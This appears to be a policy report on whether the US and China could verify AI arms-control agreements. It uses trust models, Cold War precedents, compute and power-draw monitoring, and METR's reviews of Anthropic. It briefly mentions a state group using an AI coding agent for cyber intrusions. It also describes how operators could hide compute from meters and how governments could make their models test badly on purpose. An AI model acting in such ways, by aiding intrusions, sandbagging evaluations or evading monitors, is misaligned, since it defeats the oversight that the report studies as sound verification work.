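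The theory was tested on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since the industrial revolution. Some changed category over time, so there are 29 episodes in total.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 episodes, including long-range missiles after 1970. Few obstacles to agreement | 16 episodes, including warships and aircraft. States rely on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections |
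| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 episodes, including nuclear technology. States need intrusive inspections but can usually tolerate them | 5 episodes, including cyber weapons, recent drones and space technology after 1970. Agreements nearly always fail |

Long-range missiles were at first hard to tell apart from space rockets. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on the missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. The United States asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s both militaries were putting their missiles in underground silos, while space agencies launched ever larger rockets from well-known sites above ground. American intelligence could now tell the two apart from a distance. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the superpowers agreed on limits.

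Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are still hard to tell apart, since a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. States accepted inspectors anyway, because a tour of a nuclear plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Moscow would use inspections for industrial espionage, but only against the nuclear industry. They also saw an advantage in letting the Soviets confirm that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

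Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times, in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock with it to disable it. Soviet negotiators kept asking to put the US Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans replied that it was a civilian vehicle but found no way to prove it. By then satellites also guided weapons, gathered intelligence and carried commercial traffic. In 1984 Reagan's government told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify, and that the inspections needed to attempt verification might disclose too much.

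These talks are useful evidence because the same governments reached other arms agreements at almost the same time. They signed the SALT II treaty on long-range weapons in June 1979, while the first anti-satellite talks were making no progress, and the INF treaty in the year the third attempt began. General hostility can't explain both results. The comparison is imperfect because Reagan also wanted to protect his missile shield, which would have shared technology with anti-satellite weapons.

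The dead zone also contains one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme, so its signature was what Kydd calls cheap talk.

### Is AI in the dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe predicted that AI would be hard to limit by agreement, but their dataset can't test this. It excludes technologies that only improve other weapons or help to make them, such as semiconductors and high-performance computers. The study's appendix rates both as widely used and hard to separate into military and civilian uses. It also gives a good reason for the exclusion: states never had much to gain from jointly limiting technologies like electricity or the internal combustion engine, so the absence of treaties on them proves little about inspections. Advanced AI may be different if governments come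 to fear it enough to want limits.

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) call AI arms control a category error because the same model can draft a legal brief and a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could see. They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote this part of their article. Dasdan likewise calls civilian and military AI research completely inseparable.

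A general-purpose model is hard to classify as civilian or military, but some systems that contain one are not. An anti-ship missile with AI targeting, for example, is recognizably a weapon. Kot's Oxford thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (2025), describes a framework by the analyst Alan Hickey that rates AI separately by its inputs, its capabilities, the tasks users give it and where they deploy it. Chips and data look much the same whatever their purpose, but a model inside a weapon is easier to classify than one still in training.

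AI may make ordinary weapons harder to recognise. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe point out that uncrewed warships don't need the living quarters that now help identify warships. A navy could fit missile launchers to an AI-steered cargo ship that looked like any other. Armies turned commercial drones into weapons during the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, and software should make such conversions faster.

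We can add the dead zone's two problems to the model. Let *s* be the damage from secrets that leak during inspections. If a state suffers this damage whatever its rival does, the trust threshold becomes (1 + *g* + *s*) / 2. Let *p* be the chance of catching a greedy state that signs an agreement and then cheats. The values below are illustrative and are for two states whose trust in each other is 0.60.

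| Limit | *g* | *s* | *p* | Trust needed to accept | Trust if monitoring finds no cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile cut | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| Military AI only, no inspections | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Military AI only, with inspections | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| All large-scale AI | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

A security-seeking state with trust of 0.60 would accept the missile cut, and this would greatly reassure its rival. The only AI limit it would accept is the one without inspections, and complying with it would raise its rival's trust by just 0.03. A narrow limit requires a state to give up little but is hard to check, and the changes that would make it easier to check would also require the state to give up much more.

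### Are training clusters an exception?

Companies train frontier models on clusters of thousands of advanced chips, which need large buildings and a lot of electricity. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that although arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, the clusters that would train a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could be an exception. If governments kept these clusters separate from the computers that run military AI, inspectors would learn little beyond what they came to check.

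Keeping the sites apart would reduce *s*, but a cluster that is easy to find may still be hard to classify. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research and intelligence agencies. Inspectors checking what it was training could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. Better analysis would increase this risk, because AI that helps inspectors spot a forbidden training run also helps them infer secrets from harmless-looking records. The inspected state would then release less information, which would make the other side more suspicious and lead its politicians to demand more access.

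Daley compares this with the test-ban talks of early 1963, when Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. That summer, Kennedy and Khrushchev concluded a treaty that left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspections.

A cap on the size of all training runs would avoid the question of which ones are military. But it would also restrict civilian AI, which a narrower limit was meant to avoid. If the cap were set above anything then in commercial use, it might affect companies little at first, but it would affect them more as they wanted to train larger models. States would still need to verify compliance, since they may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes.

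In Daley's own, less demanding example, each government would declare training runs above a certain size in advance but could still carry them out. This is a promising first step in Kydd's sense because it would place almost no burden on civilian AI, and a state that was counting on surprise would lose more by declaring its plans than one that was not. Some secrets would still leak, and how much leaked would depend on the monitoring methods.

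Governments could also make military AI easier to distinguish, as they did with missiles by moving them into silos. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that armed forces could run their AI on separate networks with distinct hardware, or use models with a technical marker that civilian ones lack. They propose that an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies set the standards, and expect companies to join for access to government contracts and markets. Separation could be a costly signal, since a greedy state would lose more than a security-seeking one if it couldn't hide military AI among civilian systems. But both militaries would also be slower to adopt commercial advances, and a state that meant to cheat would leave the marker off its military models.

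### Limiting behaviour instead of capability

Because of these problems, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states might do better to limit how they use AI than what they build. Péczeli (2024) similarly argues that arms control for emerging technologies should manage competition rather than try to limit their development. For instance, a ban on attacking hospitals with AI-run cyber weapons would not burden civilian industry or require inspectors in data centres. Promises to keep humans in control of certain weapons, which Washington and Beijing have discussed, also limit use but are harder to check from outside.

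The main drawback, as Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge, is that the victim can respond only after the damage is done. The victim also has to know who did it, which is sometimes possible. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding tool against about thirty organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. According to Dodge and Hochberg, about four of the intrusions succeeded. But Anthropic could see what the attackers were doing because they were using its service. If they had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, no company would have been monitoring how they used it.

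Limits on behaviour also build trust slowly. A state that keeps its weapons but refrains from using them gives up little until it has a good reason to use them. Suppose a greedy state would break such a limit in any peacetime year with probability 0.2, and a security-seeking state would break it, by accident or through a rogue agency, with probability 0.05. One quiet year would raise a rival's trust from 0.60 to 0.64, and five would raise it to 0.78. That gain is worthwhile, but the estimate holds only if a greedy state breaks the limit more or less at random. A greedy state that was saving its best attack for a war over Taiwan would comply every year until the war began.

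### Why the country matters as well as the technology

Kot argues that how easily states can tell civilian technology from military technology depends on politics as well as engineering. American officials worry much less about Taiwan's dominance in advanced chips than about China's progress. When they judge whether a civilian technology will reach an army, they also consider how far the state controls private firms and how closely the civilian and defence industries work together.

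For about three decades after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, American policy was based on the assumption that exporters could tell China's civilian buyers from its military ones. A 2007 rule confirmed that Washington would generally approve sensitive exports for civilian use and refuse those that would directly and significantly help the military. In 2020, about 98 percent of the dual-use goods that American firms sold to China under these controls needed no licence.

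Beijing was meanwhile making the distinction harder to draw. In 2007, Hu Jintao called for "military-civil fusion", a policy of sharing technology and other resources between the two sectors. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2016, and China's 2017 AI plan called for technology to flow in both directions. Xi's government also expanded Communist Party committees in private companies and required organisations to assist the intelligence services. The results are visible in military procurement. Researchers at Georgetown University identified 273 suppliers in the Chinese military's published AI contracts from 2020 and found that about 61 percent were private technology companies. Most had been founded within the previous decade.

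The United States at first responded company by company. By Kot's count, the number of Chinese organisations it had blacklisted for supporting the Chinese military rose from 132 in May 2019 to 712 in March 2025. These figures are approximate because Kot used a language model to sort the official reasons for the listings. The chip controls of October 2022 covered the whole country, and Kot interprets them as the point when American officials stopped trying to separate civilian buyers from military ones.

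The timing fits, but Kot cautions that growing hostility might have produced both the export controls and the belief that every Chinese company works for the army. In the 1980s, when the Soviet Union was a common enemy, the United States even sold China torpedoes and equipment for making artillery shells. Washington was willing to help both civilian and military buyers, so it didn't need to tell them apart. Kot suggests comparing periods with equal hostility but different distinguishability, but doubts that any exist.

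American officials also made mistakes. The Pentagon removed the phone maker Xiaomi and the sensor maker Hesai from its list of Chinese military companies after they challenged their listings in court, although it may have done so partly to avoid disclosing intelligence. And fusion was less complete than the slogan suggested. According to official Chinese sources, fewer than 3.5 percent of the relevant civilian companies took part in military development and production in 2016. Beijing may have damaged American trust by advertising that civilian technology would serve the army before it had achieved this, because it gave rivals a reason to treat every advance by a Chinese AI company as a military one.

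### How American AI looks from Beijing

Kot studied only American perceptions but offers some evidence that Chinese strategists have similar suspicions. Since the late 1990s they have treated the American defence industry as both a threat and a model, and China drew on close study of how the Pentagon works with private firms when it developed military-civil fusion. Some scholars think the United States still integrates its civilian and military sectors more deeply than China does. Marxist theory would also lead Party officials to doubt that any capitalist government is really separate from its big companies.

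American AI companies that once refused defence work have increasingly sought it. In November 2024, as Kreps and colleagues note, Anthropic announced that it had deployed Claude in a top-secret setting to help the agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons evaluate risks. In April 2026, the company disclosed that a newer model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in all the major operating systems and browsers. It gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could defend themselves. But attackers can use the same flaws, and a Chinese official has no way of confirming that American intelligence agencies are only repairing them.

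Americans would say that their companies work with the military by choice, while Chinese companies can be compelled. The difference is real and affects what companies might refuse to do, but it matters less to a Chinese planner who wants to know whether the Pentagon will have the best American models in a war. It probably will, whether companies supply them by choice or under compulsion. Washington could therefore cancel a military AI programme without reassuring Beijing much, because commercial models could replace it.

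## Can the two sides measure each other's AI capabilities?

Beijing's concern about the Pentagon's access to commercial models should depend on how good those models are. During the Cold War, governments could often use satellites to answer similar questions about missiles. In the late 1950s, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that it had very few and that the United States was ahead.

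Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that each side relied on its own intelligence to verify the SALT agreements of 1972 and 1979. The agreements limited launchers, such as missile silos, because satellites could see them. Satellite photographs couldn't show how many warheads a missile carried, so SALT II counted every missile of a type tested with several warheads as carrying several. This rule miscounted some missiles that carried only one, but both governments got the same total.

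Later treaties also gave inspectors access to the other side's facilities. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that under START I, inspectors kept a permanent presence at some of these facilities and checked every vehicle big enough to hide a banned item. New START, which replaced it, relied on periodic visits and exchanges of data. Russia stopped the visits in August 2022, during the war in Ukraine. A government can withdraw access just when its rival most wants reassurance, while satellites keep working.

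Some weapons escaped both methods. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed secret until defectors began describing it in 1989. Seismometers detected underground nuclear tests, but the tests couldn't always be distinguished from earthquakes without on-site inspections. The 1963 talks stalled over whether to allow three inspections a year or seven. Each number was a political judgment about how much doubt a government could accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a technical expert.

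The value of an inspection depended on how many tremors looked suspicious. If there were ten in a year and one was a secret test, inspectors choosing at random would have a 0.3 probability of finding it in three visits and 0.7 in seven. If there were a hundred, the probabilities would be 0.03 and 0.07, and the dispute over three or seven visits would hardly have mattered. Opponents of a ban could also argue that a state might muffle a test by holding it in a large underground cavity. Daley notes that this was physically possible, but its practical importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, so each camp could emphasise the assumptions that supported its position.

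### What a clean report is worth

Suppose a government has agreed with its rival to limit AI, and its trust in that rival, meaning the probability it assigns to the rival being security-seeking rather than greedy, is 1/3. A security-seeking rival would comply and a greedy one would cheat. The monitoring system clears a compliant state 95 percent of the time, but it also clears some cheaters.

Out of 300 such rivals, 100 would comply, and 95 of those would get a clean report. If the system misses 5 percent of cheating, 10 of the 200 rivals that cheat would also get a clean report, so a clean report would raise trust to 95/105, or about 0.90. If the system misses 40 percent, 80 of them would get a clean report, and trust would rise only to 95/175, or about 0.54.

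In general, if trust starts at *t* and the system misses a share *m* of cheating, a clean report raises trust to

0.95*t* / (0.95*t* + *m*(1 − *t*)).

| Trust before | After a clean report, 5% missed | After a clean report, 40% missed | Most cheating the system can miss if trust is to reach 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 48% |
| 1/4 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 32% |
| 1/10 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 11% |

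Rivals that trust each other least therefore need the best monitoring. The trust threshold of one half is based on the original payoffs. If misjudging the rival did more harm than in those payoffs, a monitoring system that only just reached the threshold would not be enough.

By contrast, an alarm's effect on trust depends little on how much cheating the system misses. If trust starts at 1/3, an alarm lowers it to 0.03 when the system misses 5 percent of cheating and to 0.04 when it misses 40 percent. A system that misses a lot of cheating can still provide convincing evidence when it detects some, but it can't provide much reassurance.

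The same calculation can be applied to the test-ban dispute. Suppose that a greedy Soviet Union would have held one secret test a year among ten suspicious tremors, and that inspectors never mistook an earthquake for a bomb. If inspectors found no test that year, three visits would have raised American trust from 1/3 to 0.42, and seven would have raised it to 0.63. Only the second figure is above the threshold, so under these assumptions the Americans had a reason to hold out for seven visits. With a hundred tremors, neither number of visits would have raised trust above 0.35.

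### Chips, power and training compute

Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI to missile silos. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately to count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Governments should also find it easier to track chips from the factory because few companies make them.

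Counting a country's chips shows what it could do with them, but not how it is using them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives two examples of how an AI company might divide its computing power. Research to make its models more capable takes 66 percent in the first example but only 20 percent in the second, where serving customers takes 51 percent. An inspector could count the same number of chips in both cases.

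Sales figures are a worse measure of computing power. An analyst who used them to estimate China's total in November 2026 would have counted about 600,000 Nvidia chips that were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing was keeping them out of the mainland, and would have missed the chips that Chinese companies were renting in other countries.

Electricity use should reveal more about activity, because every calculation takes energy and a meter on the power supply doesn't depend on the operator's software. But calculations differ in how much energy they need, so one reading is consistent with many amounts of computing. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) took measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips to find how much computing an operator could hide from a perfect meter. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the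 machine's declared capacity. That upper bound is deliberately cautious, but they also found a way to hide at least 41 percent. The upper bound fell to about 6 percent when the operator accepted further restrictions and let the inspector rerun the declared work.

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is closer to what a rival wants to know. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until a later president revoked it. Outsiders estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the fraction of that speed the developer achieves and the length of the training run. If each of these four numbers could be off by a factor of 1.5, the estimate could be about five times too high or too low.

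In December 2026 Anthropic revealed that the estimates for its models had typically been too high. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Chief architect Sam McCandlish said, in remarks that appear in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), that these included models that had advanced the frontier and that many were well below that figure. So the American reporting rule, had it survived, would have missed some of the most capable models in the world.

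In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, since a smaller cluster is easier to hide. Vladimir Nesov, who had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ operations for Anthropic's Opus 4 models, replied that they might have needed about half as many chips as originally estimated. But Nesov noted that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. The damage to verification depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, which Anthropic's statement doesn't settle.

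Overestimates also cause false accusations. If a treaty had capped training at 10²⁶ operations, outside analysts might have accused a developer that was well within the limit. Suppose the monitoring system in the earlier example detects 95 percent of cheating but also gives a false alarm 40 percent of the time when a state is complying. An alarm would then lower trust from 1/3 to 0.17 instead of 0.03, and governments would learn to ignore alarms, including true ones.

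Even a perfect estimate of training compute would go out of date as a measure of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take less than 3 × 10²⁴ in two years. A cap on training compute would have to fall by more than 80 percent a year to keep the same models out of reach. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose that an expert panel revise the limit regularly, using tests of what models can do with a given amount of compute. That could work within one country, but Washington and Beijing would have to agree on a large cut every year, and the country with better algorithms would have a reason to hide its lead. Daley adds that a model can gain abilities by doing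 more computation on each answer, without a new training run.

### Scores, and models that outsiders haven't seen

Testing models directly avoids having to infer their abilities from inputs. American researchers can download a Chinese open-weight model and run any test on it. But a test score shows only the least a model can do, because the model may do better with different instructions or tools, and a government that wanted to look weak could have its models answer badly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

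Some developers have begun to publish a more basic measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model has learned to predict text by the end of the first stage of its training. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's record of its models' loss and proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on this measure. Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan praised loss as a research tool but thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve scientific problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

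Anthropic's charts also included three models it had not released, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic was selling, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported within hours. Anyone in Beijing who had judged Anthropic by its products had underestimated its capabilities, and found out only because Anthropic decided to publish the results.

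METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, has seen more of Anthropic's internal data than a rival government could ever expect to. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how, between August 12 and October 29, 2026, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with its researchers. METR did not ask to use the models. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. Benchmark scores alone gave a main estimate of 1.9 times, but this ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about task difficulty, most of which fit the data about as well.

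Secrecy can't explain all of that uncertainty, since METR was working from the company's own figures. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's researchers were also significantly unsure how to interpret the evidence. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but they disagreed about how much of the company's acceleration was due to AI. A spy who copied all of Anthropic's files would have the same trouble interpreting them.

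Secrecy matters more for outsiders. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just under two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

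Readers can't check these judgments. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers go faster. METR could publish its overall conclusions and say where a redaction mattered, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment more than they should. Americans who know METR may accept that, but a Chinese official would have to trust an American nonprofit's interpretation of records an American company chose to show it.

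### Why states refuse to be transparent

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is a commercial version of a problem Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman identified in arms control. A state will not accept limits on its weapons unless it can see that its rival is complying. But in a passage that Lamberth and Scharre quote, Coe and Vaynman write that transparency may also reveal weaknesses the rival could exploit in an arms race or a war. Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone is the extreme case of this conflict between verification and security.

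Even a state with nothing forbidden to hide may refuse inspections. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected one proposal for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it worried about proprietary information.

The model can represent both sides of the trade-off. Let *s* again be the damage from leaked secrets, which raises the trust a state needs to (1 + *s*)/2. The formula for a clean report gives the trust the state will have after one, and an agreement can last only if this is at least as much as it needs. The figures below are invented, and both states start with trust of 1/3.

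| Monitoring | Cheating missed | Trust after a clean report | Damage from leaks (*s*) | Trust needed | Can the agreement last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites counting silos | 10% | 0.83 | 0 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Outside intelligence on AI | 60% | 0.44 | 0 | 0.50 | No |
| Records from data centres | 30% | 0.61 | 0.2 | 0.60 | Just |
| The same records, with better analysis | 15% | 0.76 | 0.6 | 0.80 | No |
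| Filtered records, with better analysis | 20% | 0.70 | 0.3 | 0.65 | Yes |

The fourth row of the table illustrates Daley's point that analysis good enough to spot more forbidden training runs also uncovers more secrets. In that row, better analysis halves the cheating that goes unnoticed but still destroys the agreement. Even summary reports of chip use might give away secrets such as how often a laboratory runs experiments, and outages might show how reliable a country's computing power is. Combined with satellite images, hiring and publications, these reports could reveal when the next model is due.

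The monitored state also has to consider what its rival could learn from the records later. It can't take them back once it has handed them over, and the rival can store them and analyse them again with better systems.

Daley's argument applies less to monitoring that needs no permission. Satellites that counted silos also recorded their locations, which would have helped an attacker. That did not make the SALT agreements less attractive, because the satellites would have taken the photographs anyway. In the model, *s* should include only the extra secrets that an agreement exposes. Better analysis of satellite images or public data could therefore make agreements easier, even if better analysis of inspection records makes them harder. However, satellites can't see most of what matters about AI, because it happens inside buildings.

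The last row of the table shows Daley's remedy, "filterability". Inspectors would get the answer to a narrow question, such as whether a training run exceeded the limit, and the inspected state could check what else they had collected. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of extra information in six small verification tasks. Daley calls it a conjecture that the approach could work for frontier computing against a determined state.

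### Which verification methods has anyone tested?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out the most complete plan, with six layers of monitoring: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower protections, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Each layer, if fully built, is meant to verify compliance on its own.

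Several mediocre layers can together be as effective as one good one if they fail independently. At a starting trust of 1/3, a clean report from one layer that misses 40 percent of cheating raises trust to 0.54. Two such reports raise it to 0.74 and three to 0.87. But more layers also produce more false alarms. If each of the six layers wrongly accuses a compliant state 5 percent of the time, at least one will do so in about a quarter of rounds. A hidden data centre would also defeat several layers at once, because it would have no monitoring devices installed.

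Few of the methods have had a serious trial, and none of the trials below was between rival governments monitoring each other's AI.

| Method | Experience so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors counting chips | Similar inspections of missiles and nuclear plants | Hidden sites |
| Power meters | Measurements on one type of chip | Weak without the operator's help |
| Devices recording network traffic | Designs | Cover only declared computers |
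| Chips that report their own use | Some security features already common | Rivals must trust the chip |
| Regular compute declarations | A proposal for companies | Misclassified or missing work |
| Access to internal models and records | Two METR exercises in 2026 | Voluntary |
| Whistleblowers and defectors | Exposed secret weapons programmes | May take years |

Chip-based attestation, in which a chip produces a record of its use that its owner can't forge, would reveal the most, but Kimpson and colleagues say that the monitoring firmware it requires does not exist yet. It also faces political obstacles. Beijing summoned Nvidia in 2025 over suspected security flaws in the H20 chip, so it would be slow to let American chips monitor Chinese laboratories. Washington would be no more willing to accept records from Chinese chips.

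A separate device that both sides had examined might avoid this problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines one that would attach to a cluster's network connections and record the traffic for later checking. The design is still schematic, and it is not meant to find computers that a state has failed to declare.

Declarations need the least new technology. Dean and Larsen propose that AI companies log every job their chips run, sort the jobs by whether they make models more capable, and publish the totals about every two weeks after an outside audit. They accept that the basic version could not reliably verify a slowdown, but they think auditors could use extra measures to keep the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried to deceive them. Nobody has shown this in practice. Dean and Larsen also designed the scheme for companies that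 answer to a regulator, whereas a government that wanted to deceive a foreign rival could order its companies and their auditors to help.

METR has come closest to a real inspection. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the raw text of the models' reasoning. METR reported few important redactions in the pilot, unlike in its later assessment of Anthropic, so competing companies will sometimes show an outsider a good deal. But the companies had chosen METR and could refuse next time. Neither the pilot nor the later assessment tested whether an inspector could catch a company that was trying to hide something.

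Insiders have the best record of exposing programmes that states try hard to hide. The Soviet defectors are one example. Wasil and colleagues describe another, in which an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002 and international inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. A secret AI project would also need skilled people who might talk, though it might need fewer of them than a weapons programme did, and fewer still if AI took over more of the research. Timing is a bigger problem. Seventeen years passed between the signing of the Biological Weapons Convention and the first major Soviet defection, and Daley points out that detecting a training run even soon after it has finished would be too late to provide a warning.

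Daley suggests that the two countries test monitoring systems before they negotiate over them, to learn what each system detects and what information it leaks. As a precedent, the Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades working out how to monitor nuclear tests before governments agreed on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, perhaps starting with separate exercises in each country.

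Good monitoring would also build trust because a state's willingness to accept it is evidence that the state is security-seeking rather than greedy. If a security-seeking government would admit effective inspectors with probability 0.5, and a greedy one with probability 0.1, accepting them would raise a rival's trust from 1/3 to 0.71 before they had inspected anything. If greedy governments expected to fool the inspectors, and so admitted them with probability 0.4 instead, accepting them would raise trust only to 0.38.

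## Whose intentions do AI companies' actions reveal?

If the United States and China agreed to inspect each other's AI, the inspectors would spend most of their time in company buildings, but Kydd's model doesn't include companies. In it, the state decides whether to cooperate, suffers the loss if its rival takes advantage, and controls the weapons it might later use against a rival that trusts it. The Soviet state had all three roles when it scrapped its intermediate-range missiles. When an American AI company turns down military work, it makes the decision and loses the money, and the Pentagon can look for another supplier.

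This weakens the signal, partly because the wrong party pays for it. Let *f* be the share of the first-round gains and losses that falls on the government, with the rest falling on its companies. A greedy government that imitates a security-seeking one now gives up only *f*α, and a security-seeking government also risks less. The stakes that separate them become

2*t* / *f* ≤ α ≤ 2*t* / (*f*(1 − 2*t*)).

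At a trust level of 1/3, the usable range for the opening step is 0.67 to 2 if the government bears the whole loss. If the government bears a tenth of the loss, the range is 6.7 to 20, so the step has to be ten times as large to be equally informative. If the government bears none of it, no sacrifice by a company is large enough, because a greedy government would lose nothing by letting the company make it.

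That calculation assumes the government chose the step, but often the company did. Suppose a Chinese official, whose trust in the United States is 0.30, is watching whether an American company will hold back a powerful model. If the company follows its government's wishes, it holds back with probability 0.8 under a security-seeking government and 0.2 under a greedy one. If it decides for itself, it holds back with probability 0.5 under either government.

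| Chance that the company follows its government | Official's trust if the company holds back | Official's trust if it presses ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The official has to guess which row applies. Leading AI companies press ahead far more often than they hold back, so an official who overestimates the government's control over them will usually trust that government too little.

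### Four kinds of cost

*Decoding Intentions*, a brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, looks for costly signals that governments and companies could send about AI. It sorts them into four kinds, following the political scientist Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), which classifies costs by when the sender incurs them and whether the amount depends on what the sender does later. The examples below are CSET's, but the last column is this report's assessment of what a rival could learn from them.

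| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Examples in AI | Whom it informs a rival about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test models, votes in international bodies | Whoever made the promise |
| Sunk | At once, with no refund | Licensing rules for algorithms, test facilities | The state, if the rules also bind its armed forces; otherwise neither |
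| Installment | Later, whatever happens | Continuing verification, accounting for the use of chips in data centres | The state, if its own computers are covered; otherwise mainly the company |
| Reducible | At once, but it can earn the cost back | Investment in models that people can interpret | Mainly the company |

A company that publicly promises to test its models will be embarrassed if it skips the tests, so the promise is some evidence of the company's intentions. A president's promise could be evidence of the state's intentions, but the penalty for breaking it may be small. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to gain. They also point out that the usual theoretical models treat a state's aims as fixed, although new officials can bring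 different ones.

Companies spend time and money complying with a licensing law, but the law restricts the government very little unless it also covers models that the armed forces use. A greedy government could therefore pass a law that leaves out those models without giving up anything it wanted for a war.

Installment costs look more useful. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an allied country, where building the base is a sunk cost and maintaining it is an installment cost. The AI equivalent might be a system that accounts for how data centres use their chips, year after year. If the system covered a government's own data centres, a government planning a secret military project would dislike it more than a peaceful one would. But a government can stop paying installments, and Quek notes that a promise to keep paying may itself need something to tie the sender's hands.

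A reducible cost is one that the sender recovers by keeping its word. If a company spends heavily to make its models easier to interpret, it may recover the money from customers who prefer such models. This spending is some evidence about the company's plans but hardly any about the state's, since a greedy government would also like to understand the AI in its weapons.

In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of signal improved credibility when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low. The low-cost result could help rivals who can take only small steps, but it may not apply to signals of peaceful intentions. Quek was writing mainly about how a state shows its resolve to carry out a threat, and a cost that makes a threat believable doesn't necessarily make a peaceful intention believable.

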